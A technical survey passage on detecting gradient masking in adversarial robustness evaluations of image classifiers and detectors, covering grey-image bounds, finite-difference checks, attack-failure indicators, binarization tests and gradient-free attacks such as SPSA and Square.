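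The defense did have real adversarial examples. Its class score was the sum of four terms, only one of which differed much between classes. PGD aimed at that term, with more random draws per step, reduced accuracy below 5% on both digits and CIFAR-10.

More often, random sampling finds nothing on a classifier that is easy to break. Consider a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs whose weights all have the same size w. The worst change within a limit ε lowers the correct class's lead by 3072wε. Moving each input up or down by ε at random typically changes the lead by about √3072 · wε, or 55wε. The best of 100,000 such changes lowers the lead by about 4.3 times that, or 8% of the worst case. At a limit of 8/255, random sampling would therefore succeed mainly on images that a good attack could break at about 0.6/255.

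### Unlimited perturbations and the grey-image test

With no limit, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. An attack that still doesn't reach 100% success must be failing. (The exception is a classifier that gives every image the same label, which stays right on one class whatever the attacker does.)

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, the network trained on clear bubbles kept 100% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack that could change every pixel to any value. Tramèr and colleagues found the same sign in a speech recognition defense that transcribes the first part of a recording separately and rejects the recording if the result doesn't match the start of the full transcript. Its designers' attack could change the recording by any amount but still didn't always succeed. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a new version that always did. Its median change was 46 on a scale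 of 65,536 values, compared with 41 for the undefended system, so the defense had added almost no robustness.

For images, a limit of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale is already enough for a strict test. As with the handwritten digits in the error-correcting-code case, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, and the classifier's label for it is right for only one class. If sₖ is the share of test images in class k, then:

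robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 ≤ maxₖ sₖ

With ten equally common classes, the bound is 10%. If accuracy is higher, the attack must have missed adversarial examples. The bound also holds for randomized classifiers, because their expected accuracy on the grey square is a weighted average of the class shares.

The bound depends on the test set's class balance. One of the ballot datasets contains 35,429 blank bubbles among 42,679 images. On a test set with the same proportions, a classifier that labeled the grey square "blank" could keep 83% accuracy without any gradient masking.

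The same argument works for pairs of images at smaller limits. If two images from different classes differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. The classifier gives this halfway image one label, so that label must be wrong for at least one of the two originals.

A defense that can reject inputs may legitimately pass the grey-image test, since rejecting a grey square is reasonable. It can't pass the unlimited test this way, because the attacker can submit an unaltered picture from another class. If the defense rejects that picture, it also fails on normal images.

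### Curves that stay flat or rise

Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the perturbation limit grows. Plotting measured accuracy against the limit makes any rise easy to see. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change give the whole curve in one run, because the evaluator can sort the images by the size of the change each one required. PGD needs a separate run for each limit, or a search for the smallest successful limit on each image.

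The ballot network trained with borderline marks clearly broke this rule. Under cross-entropy, its accuracy was 16.8% at 4/255 but 64.7% at 16/255. An attacker could reuse the successful images from 4/255 at the larger limit, so the true accuracy at 16/255 is at most 16.8%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that accuracy under attack also did not fall steadily for VGG-16, a larger network.

The next table shows four curves from Räber and colleagues, all for ImageNet classifiers that receive images through learned codecs. For the second row, they replaced the codec's gradient with random noise.

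| Defense and attack | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, 400 steps | 79.2% | 79.1% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 77.8% |
| Hyperprior, noise as gradient | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.2% | 78.7% | 76.6% |
| CRDR, high realism, 10 steps | 62.0% | 46.1% | 36.1% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
| CRDR, high realism, 400 steps | 62.0% | 36.9% | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |

Hyperprior's curve is almost flat, and noise did slightly more damage than the real gradient at the two largest limits. The rise from 78.9% to 79.2% is too small to mean anything by itself. The stronger evidence is that making the limit eight times larger barely helped the attack.

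A flat curve can have causes other than gradient masking. If an evaluator raises the perturbation limit but keeps ten steps of 1/255, the attack can't reach the higher limit. A classifier may also be robust over part of the range, as the ballot network trained on clear bubbles seemed to be.

### Why a curve that falls to zero proves little

The two CRDR curves in the table are another counterexample to Räber and colleagues' argument that success at large limits makes the results at small limits more trustworthy. The 10-step curve falls steadily and shows none of the signs discussed so far, yet it overstates robust accuracy at 4/255 by at least 17 percentage points.

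A simple model explains how this happens. Suppose a partly masked gradient leads the attack along such a poor route that it needs c times the smallest sufficient change to break each image. If A(ε) is the true robust accuracy, the evaluator measures:

A_measured(ε) = A(ε/c)

The measured curve is the true curve stretched sideways by a factor of c. It starts at the same accuracy, falls steadily and reaches zero. If true accuracy reaches zero at 4/255 and c is 4, measured accuracy reaches zero at 16/255. At 4/255, the evaluator measures the true accuracy for 1/255, which could be high.

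The model also explains why the grey-image test detects only severe failures on photographs. If the true curve reaches zero at 4/255, the stretched curve is still above zero at a limit of 0.5 (about 128/255) only when c is more than about 32. Handwritten-digit classifiers often withstand much larger changes, so for them a smaller stretch is enough to fail the test.

### When none of the signs appears

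Athalye and colleagues believed that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not obfuscate gradients. Its designers had tested for all five signs, and new attacks did not disprove the claimed accuracy. Together, these results are decent evidence, but the absence of the signs alone is not. Carlini and colleagues describe their own longer checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect some completely ineffective defenses to pass it.

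Tramèr and colleagues tested a defense that trains a separate detector for each class. Its designers had attacked both the individual detectors and the full system. Their evaluation seemed sound to Tramèr and colleagues, who initially expected the defense to survive. But the designers' attack on the full system tried to raise the detector scores for all the wrong classes at once, when it only had to fool the detector for the class that the classifier predicted. Targeting one wrong class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. Gradient masking was not the problem here, but an evaluator who relied on the absence of warning signs would still have believed the 30% figure.

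Räber and colleagues applied a version of the same inference to CRDR, reasoning that its robustness wasn't just masking because the codec's own gradient gave the best attack, or close to it. At a limit of 16/255, however, the trained stand-in sometimes gave a better attack. They suggest that unusual inputs at this limit increase masking, which contradicts their argument that the limit doesn't affect masking.

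*Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) relies on the inference more heavily. It studies object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. One detector, EMS-YOLO, is a spiking neural network, whose units send binary pulses when their input crosses a threshold. A hard threshold has no useful gradient, so EMS-YOLO's designers trained the network with a smooth substitute for it.

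Ten steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255 reduced EMS-YOLO's accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, but the detector still output 71% as many detections as before. A stronger attack, APGD with 100 steps, left a slightly higher score of 0.056. Kang and Baek noticed that this resembles obfuscated gradients but concluded that the gradient was informative. They cited that transfer attacks were weak, that a modified attack affected only this detector, and that PGD removed more detections as it ran for more steps.

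The difference between 0.042 and 0.056 is weak evidence of masking. The attack is designed to lower the total confidence of all detections, not the accuracy score, so a better optimizer can remove more detections while lowering accuracy slightly less. The difference is also smaller than the variation of up to 0.03 that Kang and Baek report between runs on unaltered images.

A more serious sign in their results is that ten-step PGD removed fewer detections as the limit grew: 75% at 2/255, 72% at 4/255 and only 29% at 8/255. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so the attack should not get so much worse. It minimizes total confidence rather than the number of detections, so this doesn't prove that it failed. But APGD removed 89% at 8/255, which suggests that ten-step PGD fell far short of its objective. Each PGD step was a quarter of the limit, so the steps were four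 times longer at 8/255 than at 2/255 and may have overshot on a rugged loss surface.

The gradient was clearly useful to some extent, since following it removed 92% of the detector's accuracy. It is still unclear whether the gradient was also partly masked. Kang and Baek did not test attacks that query the detector directly, leaving them for future work.

### Why weak transfer is poor evidence

Kang and Baek call transfer attacks that beat white-box attacks the primary signature of obfuscated gradients. They found that white-box attacks did better and took this as evidence against masking, but the absence of the signature doesn't rule masking out. A successful transfer attack proves that adversarial examples exist, but an attack may fail only because the source network was too different from the target.

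EMS-YOLO differs from the other detectors in both its layers and the type of signal passed between units. Perturbations transferred poorly in both directions, as expected if the networks simply had different weaknesses.

The index that Kang and Baek used to report transfer is also hard to interpret. It is the percentage of accuracy lost minus the percentage of detections lost, so a value near zero can mean either no damage or almost total damage. For attacks transferred to EMS-YOLO, the index was −13 or lower. Unless accuracy rose, those attacks must have removed at least 13% of the detections, although Kang and Baek call them inert.

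k-Winners-Take-All shows how misleading weak transfer can be. Its designers attacked an independently trained copy of the network and called this the strongest black-box attack. The defense seemed to resist it, but a direct attack later reduced accuracy to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues explain that two networks with the same architecture can still develop very different internal features if training starts from different random weights. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

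A failed transfer attack is only weak evidence against masking. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier has a 50% chance of being masked, and that transfer attacks beat gradient attacks on 30% of masked classifiers and no unmasked ones. If the transfer attack does worse than the gradient attack, the probability of masking falls only to 0.35/0.85, or about 41%.

To make the test more informative, Carlini and colleagues recommend a source network that is as similar as possible to the target and trained on the same data. If a defense adds layers to an existing network, the evaluator should try the network without those layers as the source. They also suggest attacking several source networks at once and keeping images that the source misclassifies with high confidence.

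### A results table to diagnose

An imaginary defense has a claimed robust accuracy of 64% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The classifier is deterministic and was tested on 1,000 photographs from ten equally common classes. Each PGD run had 100 steps, with a step size of one tenth of the limit. Readers may want to work out how each row affects the claim before reading on.

| Attack | Limit | Accuracy |
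|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 64% |
| One gradient step | 8/255 | 58% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 63% |
| PGD | 128/255 | 31% |
| 10,000 random samples per image | 8/255 | 87% |
| Transfer from an independently trained network | 8/255 | 79% |
| Gradient-free attack | 8/255 | 41% |

PGD at 8/255 is the source of the claim. On its own, it shows only that robust accuracy is at most 64%.

The one-step attack leaves 58% accuracy, which already disproves the claim. It broke at least 60 images that survived PGD. Short steps can't explain why PGD failed on these images, because it took enough of them to cross the allowed range many times.

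Doubling the limit to 16/255 lowered accuracy by only one point. This is suspicious, but a classifier could be robust over that range.

At a perturbation limit of 128/255, the attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey square, so true robust accuracy is at most 10%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 210 images at that limit. This doesn't show how many it missed at 8/255.

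Random sampling found adversarial examples for about 30 images. The evaluator should check whether PGD failed on any of them. If it didn't, this row doesn't help distinguish gradient masking from real robustness, because random sampling usually fails even on networks that are easy to break.

The transfer attack may have done worse than PGD only because the source network was too different from the defended one, though the designers might present the result as evidence that the gradient is sound.

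The gradient-free attack gave the most damaging result. It fooled the model on at least 230 images where PGD failed, all within the claimed limit, and lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy to 41%. If the designers counted an image as robust only if it survived every attack at 8/255, the bound might fall further, perhaps to 35%. They should exclude the runs at 16/255 and 128/255, which allowed larger changes.

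The table also shows that the gradient can't be zero on every image, because PGD would then have left accuracy close to 90%. A rugged loss surface would fit all the rows, but so would a mistake in the PGD code.

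## Tests that inspect the gradient and the attack

An evaluator can't tell a rugged loss surface from a mistake in the PGD code by reading a results table, but can check for each by running the model. The table in this section lists six checks in the order an evaluator would run them, from least work to most. It gives the usual result for a saturated output layer such as log-softmax, for a JPEG step, and for a network of smooth operations whose gradient still misleads the attack.

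| Check | Saturated output layer | JPEG step | Misleading smooth network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count zero and invalid gradients | Many, on confident images | Nearly every image, or an error | None |
| Repeat in 64-bit arithmetic | Most zeros disappear | No change | No change |
| Attack the logits | Accuracy falls | No change | Little change |
| Replace one component | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls only if one component is at fault |
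| Compare with finite differences | Both are near zero | Depends on the step size | Agreement at small steps only |
| Plot the loss along the attack's path | Flat | Flat | Uneven, or stuck |

### Counting zero and invalid gradients

The evaluator computes the input gradient for each test image and counts three outcomes: every entry is zero, some entry is infinite or invalid, or the code stops with an error. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates a version of this check on ten images and reports a failure if any image has a zero gradient or causes an error. Ten images are enough to expose JPEG compression, which blocks the gradient almost everywhere. Counting over the whole test set is safer, because if an output layer saturates on only 10% of images, a sample of ten misses the problem about 35% of the time.

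*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, runs PGD against a defensively distilled digit classifier with a perturbation limit of 0.3. The attack failed on all three test images after 200 steps of 0.005. Together, the steps were long enough to cross the allowed range several times, so the remaining possible cause was the gradient, and the tutorial plots its norm at every step.

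If the gradient for an image is zero, the attack got no information from that image. The image may still be robust, as some of the clearly marked ballot bubbles seemed to be at small perturbation limits. Finding no zero gradients rules out only the crudest kind of masking. The front ends built by Boytsov and colleagues would pass this test because their gradients had ordinary sizes.

### Higher precision and the logits

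If the gradient contains zeros, the evaluator converts the weights and the input to 64-bit floats and counts the zeros again. Zeros caused by underflow disappear unless the logit margin is above about 700. Tanh rounds to exactly 1 at an input of about 19, instead of about 9 in 32-bit, so the error-correcting-code defense would also recover some of its gradient. The gradient through JPEG's rounding stays zero because that is the correct derivative.

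Next, the evaluator replaces cross-entropy with a loss computed directly from the logits. In the SecML-Torch example, this reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% with the rest of the attack unchanged, including the number of steps and the step size. The drop is clear evidence that the softmax and cross-entropy had masked the gradient. A defense with a JPEG step would keep its accuracy under both losses, since the gradient still has to pass through the rounding.

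A logit loss can fail too, so the evaluator should keep the cross-entropy result. Pintor and colleagues attacked a defense called deep neural rejection, which adds an extra "reject" class to the classifier. APGD reduced the defense's accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with the difference-of-logits ratio. The defense gives nearly equal scores to all classes on unusual images, which makes the denominator of that ratio extremely small.

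### Replacing one component at a time

The evaluator then applies BPDA to a suspect layer, usually replacing its backward pass with the identity, and repeats the attack. If accuracy falls, the layer was preventing the original attack from finding adversarial examples. This check can detect masking caused by an output layer, a JPEG step or a smooth front end, but not masking spread through the weights of the whole network, as in catastrophic overfitting.

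If a JPEG step and a saturated softmax in the same network both have a slope of zero, repairing either one alone still leaves a gradient of zero. The evaluator should therefore replace all the suspect layers first, confirm that the attack works, and then restore them one by one to see which ones make it fail.

Pintor and colleagues tested JPEG compression in front of a network that also had a reverse sigmoid layer, which another defense had added to give attackers misleading gradients. They replaced both layers on the backward pass and also switched from DeepFool to PGD. Accuracy fell from 74% to 1%. (The paper's text gives 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 test images.) The combination was therefore not robust, but we can't tell from this result how much each layer contributed to the masking.

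### Finite differences

The next check compares the slope from backpropagation with a slope measured from the loss itself. The evaluator chooses a direction v of length 1 and a step size η, and computes:

s(η) = [ L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ] / 2η

If the gradient is correct and η is small enough, s(η) should be close to v · ∇ₓL, the slope along v that backpropagation gives.

The choice of η can reverse the test's result on a staircase function. In the earlier JPEG example, a coefficient of 37.4 decodes to 32 with a quantization step of 16. The table shows the slope of the decoded value when the evaluator moves the coefficient by h in each direction.

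| h | Decoded value at 37.4 − h | Decoded value at 37.4 + h | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 3 | 32 | 48 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 32 | 48 | 1 |
| 64 | −32 | 96 | 1 |

Backpropagation through the real codec gives a useless gradient of 0, while BPDA with the identity gives a useful gradient of 1. Finite differences agree with the gradient of 0 at h = 1, an eighth of a grey level of brightness, but with the gradient of 1 at h = 64, or eight grey levels. An evaluator who tries only tiny steps and treats agreement with backpropagation as proof that there is no masking would miss the masking in a JPEG defense.

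Agreement at a small step therefore means the code differentiates correctly. To find out whether the gradient is useful, the evaluator has to repeat the comparison with steps as long as the attack's. For a smooth front end with steep ripples, the two values would agree at the small step and disagree at the large one. Every network curves to some extent, so the evaluator should use the undefended network as a baseline.

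Finite differences of the cross-entropy loss don't reveal the log-softmax fault. At a margin of 20 in 32-bit arithmetic, the computed loss is exactly zero at x and usually at the two nearby points used for the difference. The measured slope is then zero, which is close to the backpropagated slope of around 10⁻⁹. Measuring the slope of the logit margin instead reveals the fault, because the margin still changes with the image while the computed loss doesn't.

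Very small steps also amplify errors. A 32-bit loss near 1 is accurate to about 10⁻⁷ at best, so the slope has an error of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ when η is 10⁻⁴. If the defense is random, both evaluations need the same random draws. Otherwise, a loss difference of 0.01 between two draws would look like a slope of 50 at the same η.

### The gradient check in DRIFT

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, used finite differences to argue that their defense does not mask gradients. The defense places a random choice of small filters in front of an ImageNet classifier with fixed weights. Each filter adds a correction to the image, as in the front ends of Boytsov and colleagues. Training pushes the filters' gradients to point in different directions, so that an attacker who averages over them gets conflicting information. With a ResNet classifier and a limit of 4/255, the defense kept 53.78% accuracy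 under PGD with EOT.

Guesmi and Shafique ran the check on a vision transformer, using ten random directions per image and values of η from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. The gradient had a median length of 1.67. The median difference between the backpropagated and measured slopes was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on η. They concluded that the gradients were informative and not masked.

That difference is larger than the typical slope along a random direction. At its usual input size, this network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and a random direction in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The typical slope is therefore about 1.67 / √150,528, or 0.004. Replacing the backpropagated gradient with zeros might have scored just as well.

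The error may have arisen because Guesmi and Shafique used the identity in place of the filters on the backward pass, while the finite differences measured the real filters. The poor agreement may then mean only that the identity is a bad local approximation of the filters. Either way, the poor agreement doesn't support their conclusion.

The steps were also extremely short. With η = 10⁻², a typical pixel changes by less than a hundredth of a grey level, whereas the attack can change it by four. A plot of the loss over a grid in two random directions showed no plateaus, but the loss varied by only about 5 × 10⁻⁵ across it. If these directions also had length 1, the plot covered changes of less than a hundredth of a grey level per pixel, so jumps that matter to an attack could lie far outside it.

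Another of their experiments gives more reason to suspect masking. The ResNet's accuracy under PGD with EOT was 3.70% when they trained the filters without the terms that separate the gradients, and 53.78% when they added them. Accuracy under PGD that ignored the defense was about 76% in both cases. The added terms reward differences in gradient direction and don't directly penalise misclassification. They may have made the filters harder to attack with gradients without removing many adversarial examples, although this experiment alone can't prove it.

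A more sensitive check would use the gradient's own direction for v. The predicted slope is then the full length of the gradient, 1.67 instead of 0.004, so an error of 0.005 would be negligible. However, this check can't detect when the code drops the gradient for one colour channel but computes the others correctly, because the two slopes still agree. Random directions can reveal the missing channel if the evaluator reports the error as a share of the slope.

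### The loss along the attack's path

In the last of the six checks, the evaluator plots the loss after each attack step for individual images. A flat line from the first step suggests a zero gradient. A curve that is still rising at the last step means the attack stopped too early, and one that jumps up and down suggests randomness, a rugged loss surface or steps that are too long. The plot should show the logit margin as well as the attack's own loss, because cross-entropy can stay at zero while the image moves towards the decision boundary.

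It is hard to judge how robust a network is from a smooth loss curve. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 correctly classified clothing images per network. Networks adversarially trained at different limits had quite different robust accuracy, but their average loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients were similar. The number of steps before the first mistake separated the networks better. This is partly by definition, because robust accuracy counts the images on which PGD never causes a mistake.

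### Warnings in AutoAttack

AutoAttack has included automatic checks since September 2021. Before the attack starts, it classifies the first batch of images repeatedly to see whether the scores change, which would indicate a random defense. It also checks whether the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, in which case the user has probably supplied probabilities instead of logits. Other checks look for defenses that run an optimization while classifying and for classifiers with too few classes for some of AutoAttack's losses. During the gradient attacks, it warns about images whose gradient is zero.

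The check for probabilities would have been useful for the error-correcting-code defense, whose final softmax outputs probabilities. A user could avoid the warning by taking the logarithm of the probabilities, but this wouldn't restore a gradient that tanh had already lost. For JPEG, the relevant warning is the one for zero gradients, if the attack can run through the codec.

These warnings don't change the reported accuracy. Boytsov and colleagues call the warning for random defenses "easy-to-miss". Users who follow its advice switch to a version of AutoAttack that contains only gradient attacks, so they lose the gradient-free attack that might have exposed a masked gradient.

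RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, also flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if the gradient-free Square attack lowers accuracy further than the gradient attacks do. This check would catch the single networks with front ends but probably not the random ensembles, which Square also failed to break.

### Six indicators of attack failure

The indicators proposed by Pintor and colleagues cover mistakes in the attack as well as masking:

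1. Unavailable gradient: the gradient is zero or the code can't compute it.
2. Unstable predictions: the loss changes sharply between almost identical images.
3. Silent success: the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one.
4. Incomplete optimization: the loss was still improving near the end.
5. Transfer failure: the attack fooled the simplified model it used but not the real defense.
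6. Unconstrained attack failure: the attack fails even without a perturbation limit.

The second indicator compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses at 100 random neighbours:

V = min( (1/100) Σᵢ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|, 1 )

It triggers at 10%. The fourth tracks the best loss found so far and triggers if at least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps.

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on a few images before running the full attack, because otherwise the run could be worthless. The evaluator checks the third, fourth and fifth after the run. If the attack still fails and none of the indicators has triggered, the evaluator tries it without a limit.

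Pintor and colleagues reran seven flawed evaluations on 100 images each and used the indicators to repair the attacks. The table gives the accuracy before and after the repairs.

| Defense | Indicators triggered | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 1% |
| JPEG with a reverse sigmoid | 1, then 5 | 74% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 9% |
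| Random input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained to disagree | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% |
| Detector attacked without the sign step | 4, 6 | 77% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 4, 6 | 75% | 3% |

PGD triggered no indicators on an undefended network or on an ordinary adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy. On k-Winners-Take-All, the fourth and sixth indicators still triggered after the repairs. These warnings were correct, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced a similar network's accuracy to 0%.

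The second indicator can miss gradient masking. It was zero for defensive distillation because a completely flat loss is perfectly stable. The neighbours it uses differ from the original image by at most about a quarter of a grey level per pixel, so it can also miss a loss surface that is rugged only over longer distances.

The sixth indicator is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more published defenses and found that unlimited attacks failed on two to ten of the ten images for each defense. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. These failures justify trying other attacks on these networks, but they don't refute the claimed accuracy, because they don't show that the attack missed any adversarial examples at 8/255.

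The third indicator revealed a bug in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). The code returned the last image even when only an earlier one had fooled the classifier. On k-Winners-Take-All, this caused successful attacks on 23% of the images to be counted as failures.

### Planting an adversarial example

All of these checks test for known kinds of failure. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) instead test whether an attack can solve a problem with a known answer. Their binarization test changes the classifier so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist, then runs the original attack to see whether it finds one.

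The evaluator builds a new two-class classifier around each test image:

1. Take the image and 999 random points around it, well inside the perturbation limit, and label them 0.
2. Take a point where every pixel has moved up or down by the full limit, and label it 1.
3. Run all the points through the defended network up to its last layer and record the features.
4. Train a new linear last layer that separates the two labels perfectly, and skip the image if this is impossible.
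5. Attack the new classifier from the original image with the defense's original attack code.

The point labelled 1 is within the limit and gets a different label from the original image, so it is an adversarial example by construction. An attack that finds no adversarial example has therefore failed. The earlier layers are unchanged, so a JPEG step or a rugged feature extractor obstructs the attack as it did in the original evaluation.

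Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on 512 CIFAR-10 images per defense and required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of them. As a control, they ran a random search. If random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy. They made the test harder by moving the decision boundary very close to the planted example.

The original attacks failed the test for 11 of 13 published defenses. These defenses include the error-correcting-code defense, thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and the Max-Mahalanobis defense, so the test works for both output faults and non-differentiable input steps. Better attacks had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

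Replacing the output layer can remove the fault that the evaluator wants to find. For example, a plain linear layer with moderate logits would hide saturation. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore rescaled the new logits to match the original range. For the error-correcting-code defense, they trained a set of new output layers that imitated the original arrangement.

Both passes were mistakes. In one case, the attack worked, but the evaluation code made it move away from the predicted label instead of the correct one. On images that the classifier already got wrong, this sometimes corrected the error. The test can't reveal this mistake because the modified classifier is always right before the attack. Counting the images that were wrong before the attack and right afterwards would expose it. In the other case, random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so the test was too easy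 to be informative.

Adversarial examples remain valid even if the attack that found them fails the test. Four of the improved attacks also failed it, although they had greatly reduced the defenses' accuracy. Their failure suggests that even stronger attacks may exist.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. The modified classifier has only two classes, so the test can't show how well an attack chooses among nine wrong classes, which mattered for several defenses described earlier. Classifiers without a linear last layer need a different version of the test, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that creating one may be impossible for some generative models. Defenses that reject suspicious images need two tests, one in which the planted example escapes the detector and one in which the attack has to trigger the detector. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least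 one of these tests.

### Canaries in the training data

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, also plant test cases, but before training. They take a small share of the training images and replace each label with the most likely wrong one. After training, they select the images for which the network has learned the false label and use a targeted attack to try to make it predict the true one.

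They choose images that a reference network, trained on the original labels, suggests will be easy to flip. If m is the true class's logit minus the logit of the most likely wrong class, the score is:

m − ε ‖∇ₓm‖₁

The second term is the largest margin drop that the gradient predicts within the limit. The images with the lowest scores become canaries.

On CIFAR-10, Jung and Szyller turned 1% of the training images into canaries with false labels and trained a network using the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. The network learned 67.40% of the false labels. A 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255 restored the true label for 91.10% of those, compared with a 36.82% success rate for ordinary attacks. With TRADES, the network learned 98.00% of the false labels, and the attack restored the true label for 64.29% of those.

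Both methods plant test cases, but only the binarization test guarantees that a successful perturbation exists, so a failure on that test counts against the attack. A canary may have no perturbation within the limit that restores its true label. If PGD fails on a canary, the network may be robust at that image or its gradient may be masked. The lower rate for TRADES could have either cause.

Jung and Szyller chose images near the boundary and gave them labels that contradict their content, so these should be easier to change than typical test images. The high recovery rates therefore don't mean that the ordinary evaluation missed adversarial examples. Canaries are useful for finding a network's weakest points, but they remain unproven as a test for masking. The experiments covered established forms of adversarial training and defenses with proofs, but no defense known to mask its gradients.

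### Evaluations undone by faulty code

Zimmermann and colleagues were the first to break two defenses, one of which had a claimed robust accuracy of 60.15%. The attack originally used to evaluate that defense found an adversarial example for only 4% of the modified classifiers. This result led them to a mistake in the treatment of batch normalization, which rescales the values in a layer using their average and spread. The average and spread should be fixed once the network is trained, but the evaluation code let them change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze them and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly and reduced the defense's accuracy to at most 1%.

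Finite differences might have missed this mistake. If both slopes are computed before the network is frozen, they can agree perfectly and still be slopes of the wrong classifier. A quicker check would have been to classify the same image alone and in different batches, since a frozen network should give it nearly the same logits each time.

Defenses based on diffusion models take many random steps, so the gradient code is long and easy to get wrong. Kassis and colleagues (2025), as summarised in Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), found that earlier evaluations had used flawed gradients and tested each image with only one random run of the defense. When they used correct gradients from their toolkit, DiffBreak, and enough random runs, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several runs.

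Finite differences with fixed noise work well for finding the flawed gradients. Each comparison needs only two forward runs of the defense, so it doesn't use the memory that backpropagating through every step would require. The evaluator would find the sampling problem by classifying each attacked image many times.

Another defense, Sabre, depended on an even smaller mistake. The title of Carlini's 2024 paper on it ends "fixing 1 line of code breaks Sabre", and Jung and Szyller cite the case as an example of a methodological flaw. Among the direct checks, finite differences can catch a faulty line that corrupts the derivative, and the third indicator catches one that discards successful images. The binarization test doesn't require a guess about the cause, because a faulty line that still runs in the modified classifier should also stop the attack from finding the planted example.

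## Gradient-free attacks, adaptive attacks and proofs of robustness

An evaluator who distrusts a classifier's gradient can use an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs. If the attack succeeds, it proves that adversarial examples exist, regardless of what went wrong in backpropagation. If it fails, the evaluator has only an upper bound on robust accuracy and needs a proof to get a lower bound.

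### Estimating the gradient from random changes

The simplest way to measure a gradient without backpropagation is to adjust one pixel value at a time and record how the loss changes. This takes two runs of the classifier per value, so a single attack step requires 6,144 runs for a 32 by 32 colour image and 301,056 for a 224 by 224 one.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Uesato and colleagues used against published defenses in 2018, moves all the values at once:

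g ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ · [ L(x + δvⱼ) − L(x − δvⱼ) ] / 2δ

Each vⱼ is a random list of +1s and −1s with one entry per pixel value, δ is the size of the change, and n is the number of random lists. If δ is small and the loss is smooth, the fraction is close to the sum of gₖvₖ over all pixel values k. Multiplying it by the entry for pixel value i gives:

vᵢ Σₖ gₖvₖ = gᵢ + Σₖ≠ᵢ gₖvₖvᵢ

The first term is the slope the attacker wants. The second is noise that averages to zero over many draws.

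SPSA takes 2n model runs per step, so a 100-step attack with n = 128 takes 25,600 runs per image. Its gradient estimates are also rough. If all the gradient entries have the same size, SPSA gets about 58% of their signs right on a 32 by 32 image and 51% on a 224 by 224 one. A PGD step with those signs raises the loss roughly 16% as much as a step with perfect signs on the smaller image, and 2% as much on the larger one. The attack can still succeed because the errors partly cancel over many steps, but larger images need far more runs.

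δ has to be large enough to change the result of JPEG's rounding. If the code rounds pixels to whole numbers before compressing them, changes of 0.1 grey levels have no effect and the gradient estimate is zero, as with backpropagation. With δ at 2 grey levels, the two versions of a greyscale image compressed at quality 50 decode to different lowest-frequency values in about a fifth of the blocks. The loss then changes, which gives the attack a nonzero gradient estimate.

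When a large margin saturates the softmax, the computed cross-entropy loss stays at zero, as in the finite-difference check, so SPSA has to use the logit margin instead. An attacker who sees only probabilities can compute log pᵢ − log p_y, which equals the difference between the two logits until the smaller probability underflows.

Neither measurement helps if an earlier operation has rounded away the difference. In the error-correcting-code defense, tanh turns every output above about 9 into exactly 1, so small changes to such outputs don't affect any later score. The attacker then needs either changes large enough to bring an output back below about 9 or access to the values before tanh.

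### Random search and attacks that use only labels

Square, the gradient-free attack that exposed the single networks with front ends, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It starts by shifting the image's columns up or down by the full perturbation limit. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random square region of the image.
2. In each colour channel, shift the whole region to the upper or lower limit at random.
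3. Keep the change if it reduces the logit margin, and otherwise undo it.

The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds. Each try takes one run of the classifier, and AutoAttack allows 5,000 tries per image by default.

Uniform squares work well against JPEG because compression mostly preserves coarse patterns. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, flipping an 8 by 8 block from the lower limit to the upper one brightens it by 16 grey levels and moves its lowest-frequency coefficient by 128, or eight quantization steps of 16. Square only compares the margins of two images, so the gradient at either image doesn't matter.

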